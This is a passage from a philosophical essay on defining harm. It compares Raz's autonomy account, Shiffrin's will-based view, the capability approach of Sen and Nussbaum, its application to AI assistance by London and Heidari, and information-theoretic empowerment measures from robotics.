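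A threshold causes a different problem in a definition of harm. If harming people means pushing them below the threshold, neither Ana's colleague nor the thief who robbed the billionaire harmed anyone. If any loss of opportunity counts, as Raz's sentence about depriving people of opportunities suggests, both did, but the threshold then has no role in identifying harm. Raz mainly uses the threshold to say what governments must provide. He has to rely on what people owe each other to distinguish harms from the many small losses of opportunity that people inflict on each other every day.

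### The willing slave

The Stanford Encyclopedia explains Raz's condition of independence with the example of a slave who spends his days on valuable activities, all of which he would choose even if his owner had not ordered them. He acts under another person's command, so he is not autonomous, however good his options are.

Arguably, though, the slave's options are not good at all. If he chose to go fishing on Tuesday, his owner would stop him, so fishing is not one of his options. It makes no difference that he never wants to go. To show that independence is a separate condition, we have to change the example. In the new version, the owner would let the slave do anything his free neighbours can do, but could legally withdraw his permission at any time. The slave now has the same options as his neighbours, but only because his owner lets him. If he still isn't autonomous, which seems right,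 then the number and value of his options cannot explain why.

The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen uses a similar case to argue that slavery is ultimately evil because it violates the slave's dignity. If two people can have the same welfare and the same degree of choice while only one of them is a slave, he argues, then the evil can't ultimately lie in lost welfare or lost autonomy. On Raz's view, owning a willing slave damages the slave's autonomy, whereas on Dan-Cohen's it might insult him without harming him. The example doesn't settle which of them is right. Raz can include independence in autonomy, but he then has to explain why being under someone's power makes a person less the author of a life that goes exactly as he wishes.

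Raz gives part of the explanation when he discusses why states should not use coercion except to prevent harm. He sets no limit in principle on the moral goals a state may pursue, but he does limit the means. He argues that criminal penalties invade autonomy in a global and indiscriminate way. Prison does, since it cuts a person off from family, work and most other pursuits. But the Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who played in England's top division wearing an electronic tag while serving a sentence for drink-driving. It would be odd to say that he lacked an adequate range of options.

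Raz's other argument covers cases like this. He says that because coercion and manipulation usually reduce people's options or distort their decisions, by social convention they express disregard or contempt even when their actual consequences are negligible. He allows exceptions, such as forcibly stopping someone from stepping in front of a car. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that it may be hard to tell an exception from a case where the convention applies. The argument is also hard to use in a definition of harm, because an act that expresses contempt but has no other effect seems to wrong people without harming them.

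Wall tries to explain how interference can make the options themselves worse. In his example, a stranger tells you that your car will probably be damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this as a threat, then learn that the stranger was warning you about construction work overhead. You no longer have reason for resentment, but you have no more places to park than you thought. Wall still thinks that wrongful interference does more damage than a natural obstacle that closes the same options, because it also makes the remaining options worse, and autonomy is worth more when a person's relations with others are good. The difference may be large if a husband or an employer interferes, and very small if a stranger does or, in Wall's view, the government of a large modern state.

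On this account, Ana's former colleague did slightly more damage than a clerical error would have. Wall also suggests that we may have an interest in other people's respect. A welfare theorist who agrees could say that the colleague harmed Ana by treating her with contempt, whatever he did to her options.

### What people owe each other

Raz says that "causing harm" means, among other things, doing something that is at least prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless justified. He therefore calls harm a normative concept, which gets its content from a moral theory. In his view, acts or omissions harm a person if they make him worse off than he was before, but also if they leave him "worse off after them than he should then be". A school that never teaches a child to read leaves her no worse off than on her first day, but it harms her because it owed her an education.

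This is a particularly strong form of the moral baseline, and it gives clear answers in several of the cases so far. Ana's former colleague harmed her if he had a duty not to sabotage her applications. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, assuming he never promised them. Raz also uses the idea to defend an active state. If a government has a duty to provide everyone with an adequate range of valuable options, failing to do so harms people, so coercing taxpayers to fund those options is consistent with Mill's harm principle.

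Tahzib argues that if harm depends on duties, as Raz holds, it does almost nothing to explain our rights and duties. Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to fine landlords who lock out their tenants, and asks whether a lockout harms the tenant. On Raz's account, she first has to find out whether the landlord owes the tenant access. If he does, she already has her reason for the fine, and calling the lockout harmful adds nothing. The same problem affects the argument, which many liberals would make, that people have a right to their beliefs because beliefs don't harm anyone else. On Raz's account, we cannot know that beliefs are harmless until we have established, on other grounds, that nobody owes it to others to believe something different.

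Raz's argument for an active state can also be adapted to support almost any other political programme. In Tahzib's examples, a moderate paternalist could argue that the government owes people protection from their own weaknesses of will, and therefore harms them if it does not make them wear seatbelts. A medieval theocrat could argue that people have an interest in avoiding eternal damnation, so the government owes them an inquisition and harms them by failing to provide one. Tahzib wants to exclude the theocrat by requiring the underlying moral theory to be at least minimally plausible, or faithful to the motives behind the harm principle. Either requirement would probably exclude him, but the first does so because his moral theory is bad, without using the concept of harm, and the second relies on an understanding of the harm principle that the definition does not provide.

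Tahzib does not think any of this refutes Raz. He accepts that Raz's account makes harm nearly redundant, but thinks it is still the best way to understand the harm principle because the alternatives are worse. Feinberg relies on fifteen maxims to decide which setbacks are wrongful, and it isn't clear what the maxims have in common. Untutored intuition can identify harm in cases of broken bones and stolen purses, but people disagree about offensive speech, public drunkenness and trespass. Comparative theories such as the counterfactual account give the wrong answers in the cases of golf clubs and heart attacks. Tahzib suspects that they make harm redundant too, since the fact that someone is worse off would then provide the explanation.

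That last suspicion seems to leave out a difference between Raz's definition and a counterfactual one. A counterfactual theorist can drop the word "harm" and still say that we have a duty not to break people's legs because it makes them worse off. If Raz replaces the word with his definition, he is left saying that we have a duty not to do what we have a duty not to do. He can avoid this circle because he thinks the duties themselves arise from people's interest in autonomy. He could say that breaking someone's leg is wrong because it damages their autonomy, without mentioning what is owed to them. This explains why it is wrong, but it removes the moral baseline, and he would need another baseline to decide whether Carl reduced Dora's options.

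### A clash with the will

Shiffrin defines harm as a condition so foreign or so opposed to a person that it clashes substantially with their will or leaves a wide gap between their will and their life. This definition uses no baseline, so we don't have to ask how the person was before, how they would have been otherwise, or what anyone owed them. Avalanches and treacherous waters can harm people in the same sense as an assailant can.

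This makes the case of the locked door much easier. Dora wants to leave and can't, so her condition is harmful, and it doesn't matter that Erik would have locked the door if Carl hadn't. Shiffrin similarly says that killing an innocent person is harmful even if someone else would have killed them immediately afterwards. We still need a theory of causation to connect Carl with Dora's condition, but we no longer need to compare her options with those in some other situation.

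Shiffrin's best-known example comes from an earlier article, *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He cannot visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man is better off overall and admits it. Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still harmed him and owes him compensation.

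Counterfactual theorists can agree that the broken arm is a pro tanto harm, so the example does not refute them by itself. Shiffrin's argument depends on comparing it with the case of a rescuer who can save an unconscious man only by breaking his arm. That man has no reasonable claim to compensation, but the islander does seem to have one, even though he too ends up far better off than he would have been. If harms and benefits were just losses and gains on a single scale of welfare, it would be hard to see why preventing a greater harm can justify breaking an arm when providing a greater benefit can't.

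Nobody gave the islander a chance to refuse the gold, but Shiffrin argues that this lack of consent does not explain the difference. She uses a case from T. M. Scanlon in which consent is not at issue. Donors may reasonably give people food and refuse to help them build a religious monument, even if the recipients would rather have the monument and are willing to go hungry for it. Donors can direct their help as they like, so the recipients' right to choose cannot be the reason to favour food. Shiffrin's explanation is that relieving harm takes priority over providing benefits.

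The option-reduction definition does not capture her judgment about the islander. For a few weeks he can't row or play the violin, but with five million dollars he can do many things he couldn't do before. Unless we treat the use of his arm as a special kind of option, his set of options has improved. So, as with welfare, a large enough gain in options offsets the loss.

Shiffrin is sympathetic to Raz's idea that harms are impediments to autonomy, but she finds it too narrow because it tends to leave out pain. She also finds it too broad, since people live with many obstacles to complete self-authorship without being alienated from their lives. For example, someone may be at ease with a home town and a mother tongue they never chose. How harmful a condition is also depends on circumstances. Shiffrin mentions nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where hearing and deaf people alike used sign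 language. Being deaf there might not have been a harm, or might have been a much smaller one than it often is where almost everyone relies on speech.

### Cases against the will

Rabenberg tries to show that harm doesn't require a clash with the person's will, and that such a clash isn't enough for harm. He imagines breaking your arm while you are unconscious and then restoring it to its original state. He thinks the first act harmed you and the second benefited you, although neither interfered with your will. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggested to him the reply that you would have objected if you could have. Rabenberg answers with masochists, who want the harm they suffer, and with Bob, who would still be harmed by a broken arm even though he is so depressed that he has no wishes, not even ones he would express if asked.

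In another of Rabenberg's cases, a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence and average ambitions, so she is content. Finally, when a parent orders a child to stop playing in the mud, the child's will clashes with her situation, but the parent has not harmed her.

The table adds what the option-reduction definition implies if we compare each person's options with those they had before.

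| Case | Clash with the will? | Options lost? | Harm, according to Rabenberg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm broken and restored during unconsciousness | Only if hypothetical objections count | No, if it heals before the person wakes | Yes |
| Masochist's injury | No | Yes, if it disables | Yes |
| Bob's broken arm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Genius with average ambitions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child called in from the mud | Yes | Yes, for the afternoon | No |

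The options view handles the masochist, Bob and the genius better than Shiffrin's does, because it depends on what people could do, whether or not they want to. Bob is slightly awkward, since we have to ask what he could do if he chose to, and he currently chooses nothing. The case of the unconscious patient is less damaging to Shiffrin's view than it appears. The patient loses no options and, on most theories, no welfare either, so anyone who shares Rabenberg's intuition has to hold that damage to the body is a harm in itself.

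The child in the mud is a problem for both views, but Shiffrin has a reasonable answer to it. She requires a substantial clash, and says that many of our preferences can go unfulfilled without making our lives foreign to us. The child's preference to stay outside when called in for supper is presumably one of these, even if the child screams. A defender of the options view could also say that the loss is too small to count, which requires a minimum size for harms, or that the parent had a right to impose it, which brings back Raz's moral baseline.

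Rabenberg also attacks the idea that harm requires no comparison. In his case Abracadabra, you have recently lost your right arm, and an unskilled magician gives you a new one that often falls asleep and hurts whenever you raise it above your head. Rabenberg aims the case at a broader theory, on which harm is any bad state, but it also applies to Shiffrin's view if the aching arm clashes with your will. The magician put you in a condition you dislike, but he plainly helped you. If he had first given you a perfect arm and then made it ache, he would have helped you and afterwards harmed you. The arm would be the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what came before. Comparing option sets gives the right answer in both cases, because a bad arm lets you do more than no arm and less than a good one.

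### Death

Death closes every option a person has, which makes it the most favourable case for theories that connect harm with options or autonomy. Shiffrin treats it as an extreme version of other harms because it makes the exercise of a person's will impossible, while they only obstruct it. On the counterfactual account, death harms people by depriving them of the good years they would otherwise have had. Philosophers call this the deprivation view.

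In *Death's Distinctive Harm*, Blatti accepts the deprivation view but thinks it leaves something out. Suppose Frida has a month to live, most of it in pain that no drug can control, and asks a doctor to help her die now. If the month would have been bad for her on balance, the deprivation view implies that dying early does her no harm overall. Blatti agrees that suicide can be rational and euthanasia justified, but argues that death still harms people like Frida because it restricts their autonomy in a way that nothing else does. Dying now removes options she would otherwise have had, such as writing to her brother or changing her mind about dying.

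Frida chose her death, so whether it restricted her autonomy depends on what autonomy requires. Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life. On the first, a life is autonomous if the person autonomously chose it, even if it leaves them with no further choices. On the second, which Wall adopts, people must go on making their own decisions. Frida's death is fully autonomous in the first sense but ends her autonomy in the second, so Blatti's argument appears to need the second. Shiffrin's theory has more difficulty with this case. Frida's death fulfils her will and does not clash with it, so Shiffrin would have to say that ending a person's will is a harm even when the person wills it.

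Blatti also has an answer to Epicurus, who argued that death cannot harm us because we no longer exist once it arrives. Blatti replies that death restricts a person's autonomy before they die. One way to understand this is through Shiffrin's remark that people are mortal for as long as they live, so being subject to death can harm them while they are alive. But a murder victim was already mortal before the murder, so an account of the harm a murderer does must also include the years of life he took.

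Deprivation theorists can easily explain those years, and they can also explain much of what Blatti wants to add. To separate the two explanations, we need a month of life that contains choices but no net welfare. Suppose Frida's pain is milder, so that the good and the bad in her last month would exactly cancel out, but lightning kills her as the month begins. If her death still seems a loss, that may be because she could have spent the month making her own decisions. But a deprivation theorist who follows Wall in treating autonomy as part of welfare will say that we left autonomy out when we added up the good and the bad. Hedonists cannot make this reply, so they have to say that her death was no loss to her.

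Blatti's claim that part of death's harm is necessary is harder to accept. Imagine that Frida is permanently unconscious for her last month. She can no longer decide or enjoy anything, so an earlier death takes no options or welfare from her, and it is not obvious what autonomy it could restrict. Blatti might say that the harm fell on her earlier, while she was still making plans that death would cut short. But then it doesn't seem to matter to her whether she dies at the beginning or end of the month.

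## Harm as loss of capability

The capability approach looks at whether a person can do ordinary things, such as eat enough, read, travel or see friends. These abilities are easier to check from the outside than whether someone is the author of their own life. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began the approach and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further, mainly to compare how well off people are. Anyone who defines harm as a reduction of options can also use it to decide which options to count.

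### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or getting around town. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which takes more than legal permission. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of someone who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

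Sen's best-known illustration is the difference between fasting and starving. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes, the two can leave people in the same nutritional state, but the person who fasts has chosen not to eat. Sen describes fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options". He suggests that we can sometimes include the alternatives in the description of what a person does, and calls the result a refined functioning.

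This helps to explain why an unused option might matter. Suppose a prisoner is on hunger strike, and her jailer secretly stops preparing the meals she has been refusing. Her body is in the same condition as it would have been anyway, but she is no longer giving up food she could have had. In Sen's sense she has stopped fasting, although she doesn't know it. Ana, however, still turns down the school to work at the museum after her colleague's call, so she is still choosing between jobs. Refined functionings give us a reason to care about the last alternative to what a person does, but not much reason to care about additional ones.

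### One bicycle, two capability sets

What people can do with their resources depends on what Sen calls conversion factors. Some are personal, such as physical condition or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Others are social, such as whether a community lets women cycle, or environmental, such as the state of the roads.

Maya and Joan own identical bicycles, and each has £100 a week left after rent and food. Each wants to visit her mother in the next village every week and to take an online course that costs £70 a week. Maya can cycle to the village for free, so she can do both. Joan has a damaged hip and has to take a taxi, which costs £60, so she can afford only one of the two.

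A person's capability set contains combinations of functionings, so Maya's set includes a combination that Joan's lacks. If we asked about visits and courses separately, we would wrongly conclude that the two women had the same opportunities. Sen (1979) used a similar comparison in his lecture *Equality of What?*. A disabled person with the same resources as someone else may have to spend much of them on a wheelchair to move around, leaving less for everything else.

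Conversion factors affect how much harm an act does. If a thief steals both bicycles, Joan loses only what she could have sold hers for, while Maya now needs taxis too and can no longer both make the visits and take the course. Other people can also shrink Maya's capability set without taking anything she owns, for example by harassing women who cycle.

### Who defines harm this way

The capability approach suggests that an act harms someone if and only if it shrinks the set of valuable functionings they can achieve. Sen and Nussbaum developed the concepts behind this definition, but they did so to assess quality of life and justice rather than to analyse harm. Writers on natural hazards and the law of damages come closest to asserting the definition itself.

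Murphy and Gardoni (2010), in *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis*, define risk as the probability that capabilities are reduced. In their example, someone can get to work by routes A, B or C and always takes A. A disaster then closes C. The person still takes A, so a study of what people do would find no change, but Murphy and Gardoni count the loss of C as part of the disaster's impact. They would also count a new route D as a gain, even if the person never used it.

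Murphy and Gardoni add that closing C will probably send more traffic onto A, which makes the journey slower. A welfare theorist would count that as a harm too. So although the passage sounds like a clear statement that losing an unused option makes a person worse off, the example would support the options view better if nobody had used C.

They also propose measuring capabilities by looking at what other people in similar circumstances have chosen and achieved. If some of Joan's neighbours with bad hips and £100 a week manage to visit relatives and study, perhaps she could too. In the first days after an earthquake this comparison is unnecessary, because almost anyone who can find shelter will take it, so people without shelter evidently can't get it. The comparison becomes more useful later, when people differ in what they want.

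In *Corrective and distributive justice in tort law*, Loth (2015) applies the approach to compensation for wrongful injury. He argues that a wrongdoer who causes damage deprives the victim of capabilities, and that compensation should restore them as far as possible. In one of his cases, a ten-year-old girl who had said she wanted to be a hairdresser suffered lasting injuries in a traffic accident. The insurance company calculated her lost earnings on the assumption that she would have stopped work between the ages of 26 and 36 to raise children and worked part-time afterwards. She therefore received less than a man in her position would have.

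The insurer estimated how her life would probably have gone, as the counterfactual account requires. Loth thinks the estimate discriminated against her because it took away the choice she would otherwise have had to keep working full-time. This supports the capability view, since the objection holds even if the insurer's statistics were accurate. But she could also have chosen another career, such as surgery, so a court that compensates her for what she could have done, rather than what she would have done, still has to decide which career to base the amount on.

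### Lists and thresholds

Loth needs a list of the capabilities that the law should protect, and he takes it from Nussbaum. She names ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a life below the threshold for any of these is not worthy of human dignity, and that every government should bring its citizens up to the threshold for all ten. She regards the list as open to revision.

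Sen defines capabilities as freedoms to achieve what people "have reason to value". He refuses to defend "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" that theorists have chosen without public discussion. He thinks communities should decide for themselves which capabilities matter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he has never explained in detail how the public should choose them.

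The two approaches differ on losses that leave a person above Nussbaum's thresholds. Suppose a surgeon's mistake costs a translator one of her six languages. If she had reason to value it, Sen's approach implies that her capability set has shrunk in a way that matters. But her abilities to read, think, work and make friends are still well above any plausible minimum, so she doesn't fall below any of Nussbaum's thresholds. Nussbaum's theory of justice is deliberately partial. It leaves open what people are owed once they have reached the thresholds, and she doesn't claim that losses above them are unimportant. But a definition of harm has to settle whether such losses are harms, and one based only on her thresholds would imply that the surgeon didn't harm the translator. A definition based on Raz's adequate range of options would have the same problem.

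Thresholds can also suggest that someone was harmed when they lost no capability. Loth discusses a Dutch case about a girl named Kelly, who was born with severe disabilities after a care provider failed to diagnose a chromosomal disorder during the pregnancy. The mistake deprived her parents of the opportunity to have an abortion. To assess damages, the Dutch Supreme Court compared Kelly's situation with that of a healthy child, although she could never have been one. Loth defends the result by arguing that a just society owes everyone a minimum level of capability. That may be an excellent reason to support Kelly, but it doesn't show that the care provider took any capability away from her.

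Nussbaum's list is more helpful with Shiffrin's islander, whose arm was broken by a gold cube worth five million dollars. Nussbaum holds that the ten capabilities are incommensurable, so more of one can't make up for too little of another. If the broken arm takes the islander below the threshold for bodily health, no amount of gold cancels the loss. This explains why he was harmed even though his options improved overall. The explanation works only if a few weeks in plaster puts someone below the threshold, and Nussbaum leaves the details of implementation to each society.

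### Insecure functionings

Two tenants live in identical flats and pay the same rent. One has a five-year lease, while the other's landlord can evict him at a week's notice but never does. Both have what philosophers call the functioning of being housed, but the second tenant's is insecure. In *Disadvantage* (2007), the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that people are disadvantaged when their functionings are insecure, not only when they lose them. In a paper on disability, Wolff writes that a good society should offer its citizens "genuine opportunities for secure functionings".

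A landlord who replaces a long lease with a weekly one makes the tenant worse off straight away. Part of the harm is an ordinary loss of options, such as being able to sensibly enrol a child in the local school for next year. The capability definition can cover the rest if it treats being housed all year, whatever the landlord decides, as a different functioning from being housed tonight. It is more doubtful whether a risk harms someone who never learns of it and never suffers from it.

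Security may also explain part of what is wrong with the position of the willing slave, who has the same options as his neighbours, but only until his owner changes his mind. But suppose the owner is so devoted to him that a change of mind is less likely than a neighbour losing the same options through illness. The slave's functionings are then at least as secure as the neighbour's, but he is still a slave. It therefore seems to matter who could take his options away, as well as how likely he is to lose them.

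### People who have learned to want little

Capability theorists object to measuring welfare by desire or satisfaction mainly because people get used to having little. Sen found that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations as a way of coping. Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences.

Suppose everyone in Leila's village has taught her that school is not for girls, and by age twelve she has no wish to go. Her uncle then persuades the village school to stop admitting girls. Leila has lost her only chance to learn to read, so her capability set has shrunk, even though she reports no loss and a simple desire theory implies that she has suffered none.

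The argument works against theories that take people's present desires at face value, but it doesn't refute the welfare view in general. On an objective-list theory, education can be good for Leila whatever she wants, and a desire theorist can appeal to what she would want if she knew what reading was like.

The capability definition also has trouble with the earlier part of Leila's story. Before her uncle intervened, she could have gone to school if she had chosen to, so she had the capability, but twelve years of teaching had made sure that she would never choose to. Many people would say the teaching harmed her more than the closure did, but under the definition the closure removed an option and the teaching did not. Nussbaum can partly answer this because her list of capabilities includes practical reason, the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and reflect critically on it.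 If the teaching damaged that ability, it took away a capability too.

The usual objection to the argument is that it lets theorists overrule people's own judgments. Suppose Leila, now forty, has thought carefully about the matter and says that being able to read would have added nothing to her life. Whether she lost a capability she had "reason to value" depends on what Sen means by the phrase. Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko distinguish three interpretations in the literature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out.

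- People have reason to value something if they have reasoned that it is valuable. Leila has reasoned that reading is not, so she lost nothing.
- People have reason to value what they would value after a proper process of reflection or public discussion. Leila may have lost something, but somebody has to judge whether her own reflection was good enough.
- People have reason to value whatever is objectively valuable. Leila lost something even if she never comes to agree.

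On the first reading, Sen gives up much of his advantage over desire theories, and on the third, the objection is correct. The second reading is the most attractive, but it is hard to apply without a view about which conclusions a reasonable person would reach. If Leila's answer is our only evidence that she reflected badly, we are using the third reading.

Sen and Nussbaum can reply that they want to protect capabilities rather than functionings, partly to avoid paternalism. Keeping the school open doesn't force anyone to attend it. This is a good reply about Leila's own conduct, but it is weaker once we use the definition in Mill's harm principle, because the state could then punish her uncle for harming her even while she insisted he hadn't.

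### Benefit and harm in AI assistance

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a formal model for judging how AI systems affect people. They write a person's functionings as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for the person's resources, s for social conditions, c for personal characteristics, and f for the way the person uses the resources. In Joan's case the bicycle belongs to x, the roads to s and the damaged hip to c. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the combinations of functionings she can reach through her choices of x and f. Her real freedom, Q\*, contains only those that meet a minimum level of every basic capability, for which London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list.

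They also define M, the set of a person's best available lives. A life belongs to M if no other life in Q is at least as good by all of the person's considered goals and better by at least one. An interaction with someone who has real freedom is then permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- it leaves at least one life in Q\*;
- for every life in M, it leaves the person able to reach a life that is at least as good by every one of their goals.

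These are conditions for permissibility, not a definition of harm, though London and Heidari say that physical, social and psychological harms are likely to violate the first condition. They explicitly allow a permissible interaction to shrink Q, so they use capabilities without treating every reduction in a person's options as objectionable.

Ana's job offers illustrate the second condition. In the table, each job represents a complete life and has a separate rating for each of three things she might care about.

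| Offer | Interest of the work | Time with family | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| School | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Insurance company | 3 | 3 | 8 |

If Ana's goals are interesting work and time with her family, M contains the museum and the school. Cancelling the insurance offer removes nothing from M, so the colleague meets the condition. Cancelling the school's offer would have violated it, even though Ana was going to choose the museum, because the school leaves her more time with her family. The condition seems a sensible middle position between counting every option and counting only the one she would take. But if pay is also one of her goals, M includes the insurance job, and the colleague violates the condition. The more goals a person has, the more of their options the condition protects, until it protects almost all of them.

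London and Heidari similarly distinguish weak benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music on request lets its owner do something new, but for most people the benefit is weak, because it improves neither their basic capabilities nor their best available lives. An AI system can meaningfully benefit an older person with early cognitive decline by helping them plan meals, shop within a budget and cook, because this helps them stay independent. If adding a trivial option is not a meaningful benefit, removing one does not seem to be much of a harm.

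A system can also fail the test while making someone safer. In another of London and Heidari's examples, a relative worried about an older person installs a device that monitors the person and reports back. If the older person values privacy more than safety, the device serves the relative's idea of a good life. London and Heidari call this unjustified paternalism. They analyse coercion, deception, exploitation and domination in related ways, as interactions that typically shrink or worsen M to suit somebody else's goals.

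They also point out that people who rely on an AI system for important tasks become vulnerable to its faults. The meal planner may widen its user's capability set while making some of her functionings less secure, which Wolff and de-Shalit would count as a disadvantage. Another difficulty is that the model treats a person's goals as fixed. If an assistant gradually led its user to want less, her new M might contain nothing the assistant had taken away. The first condition would reveal a problem only if no life above the minimum remained open to her, so the model leaves part of Leila's problem unsolved.

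More recent work on AI has drawn on Nussbaum's version in particular. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) adopts her idea of capabilities as substantial freedoms, which people may or may not exercise. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) holds that removing any of her central capabilities violates human dignity, but that expanding capabilities does not always increase flourishing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers have concentrated too much on avoiding harm, and should also build systems that support human flourishing. Supporting flourishing seems to be a separate goal from avoiding harm. If so, a system can fail to help people flourish without harming them, and we need a baseline to distinguish failing to help from harming.

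### Deciding which functionings are valuable

Some capability theorists define a capability neutrally, as any freedom to do or be something, good or bad. This is useful to researchers, who may need to know, for example, how many husbands can beat their wives with impunity. But if harm were the loss of any such capability, a police officer who stopped one of these husbands would be harming him, and a shop that stopped selling one of two equally good brands of washing liquid would be harming its customers. Counting only valuable capabilities avoids both of these odd results, though it requires the same kind of judgment as Raz's valuable options.

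Rutger Claassen's *Externalities as a basis for regulation* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about economics. Economists often justify regulation by pointing to externalities, which are effects of a transaction on people outside it. Claassen argues that we need a theory of people's basic interests to judge when such an effect is a harm, just as we do for Mill's harm principle.

An options theorist who accepts this can no longer define harm without a theory of the good. Murphy and Gardoni recommend capabilities partly because they think liberal governments should keep a range of ways of life available without promoting any one of them. But they define capabilities as opportunities to achieve valuable doings and beings. A government that follows them has to take a position on whether schooling is worth having, though it can stay neutral between Leila's neighbours who send their daughters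 to school and those who don't.

Nussbaum answers that people with very different ideas of a good life could all accept her list for political purposes. Her critics doubt this, and some think she leaves too little room for democratic debate. Sen would leave more of the decision to public reasoning. But if Leila's village held that discussion, most participants would have grown up with the same lessons as Leila, and they might well conclude that a girl has no reason to value reading.

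## Measuring lost options in machine learning

If Leila's neighbours cannot agree on which options are worth having, we could try to measure people's options without deciding what any of them is worth. Machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to do this, because the designers of a household robot, for example, don't know what its owner will want on a given day. The usual solution is for the robot to infer a reward function, which scores how much she likes each outcome, and then act to raise the score. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) points out that these inferences are often mistaken, and that acting on a slightly mistaken one can do damage. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) adds that people's preferences change, and that we cannot always work them out from behaviour.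 But a robot can help its owner without knowing what she wants by giving her more options. For example, unlocking a door helps her whether she is going to the kitchen or the garden.

The best-known measure, empowerment, comes from research on animals and simple robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted to avoid designing a new utility function for every system and task. They also doubted that animals could have learned to survive from fatal mistakes alone. They noticed that a bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money, and that in each case the agent has more options. Players of the board game Othello also do better, on average, with more moves to choose from.

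Counting moves is too crude, though, because two moves can lead to the same result, and one move can lead to different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

### Empowerment

Vera is standing in a corridor and is about to go into one of eight rooms. If all eight are equally likely, we need three yes-or-no questions to find out which one she ends up in, so our uncertainty is 3 bits. Information theorists call this uncertainty entropy and write it H. The mutual information between an action A and the resulting state S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the state:

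I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty before we know what Vera did, and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If she always reaches the room she heads for, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 3 bits.

The figure depends on how likely she is to choose each room. If she always goes into the first one, we have no uncertainty to reduce, and the mutual information is zero even though every door is open. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this by taking the largest value over all the ways she could distribute her choices. An agent's empowerment over the next n actions is

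max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where Aⁿ is the sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for Aⁿ. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line, the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, emphasise, it describes what an agent could do and not what the agent actually does.

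Salge and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Vera can reach eight rooms, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone locks four of them, it falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and she loses 1 bit whether the locked rooms contained food or fire.

Ana's three job offers give her 1.58 bits of empowerment, and her former colleague's call leaves her with two offers, or 1 bit. Empowerment is one possible V in the option-reduction definition, and it measures how many options she has, regardless of how good they are.

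The logarithm improves on simple counting in one respect. Vera loses 0.19 bits when she loses one room out of eight, and a whole bit when she loses one out of two, which fits the idea that an option matters more to people who have few. The results are less plausible at the bottom of the scale. Someone who can reach only one state has an empowerment of zero, and Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. That is a good way to keep a robot from getting stuck, but a definition of harm should not imply that trapping someone in a lift for an hour is as bad as killing them.

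### Noise

Suppose all eight doors are open but the lights are off. The corridor runs in a ring, and half the time Vera ends up in the room after the one she was heading for. If we know which room she was heading for, there are still two equally likely rooms she could be in, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Switching off the lights reduces her empowerment as much as locking four doors would, although she can still end up in any of the eight rooms.

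This seems right, because Vera can no longer go to the third room just by choosing to. But the measure gives the same figure for two different situations. With four doors locked, she can certainly get to the remaining rooms, while in the dark she can probably get to any room. The difference matters to her if she badly needs something from one particular room.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict, since that behaviour acts as noise. The paper presents this as useful, because an agent that maximises its own empowerment then learns to avoid collisions. But if lowering someone's empowerment were the same as harming them, a toddler running around a corridor at random would harm everyone in it, and might do more harm than a bully who always blocked the same door.

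### Describing the states and choosing the horizon

To count the states an agent can reach, we have to decide when two states are different. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if we record only which page is showing, but different results if we include what the reader sees and feels along the way. Similarly, giving Vera a pen and paper adds no states if a state is just the room she is in, but it adds an enormous number if we include what she might write.

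Klyubin and colleagues argue that only effects the agent can perceive should count. A brain surgeon might observe that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes the measure as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. The rule suits an organism that has to find its way around, but it gives odd results for people, who often care about things they will never perceive. Taking away someone's right to make a will would not reduce their empowerment, because they won't be there to see who inherits.

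The rule also keeps many distinctions that nobody needs. In a 2005 example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes detect. This ability increases the animal's empowerment, whether or not the flash is "useful" in the ordinary sense.

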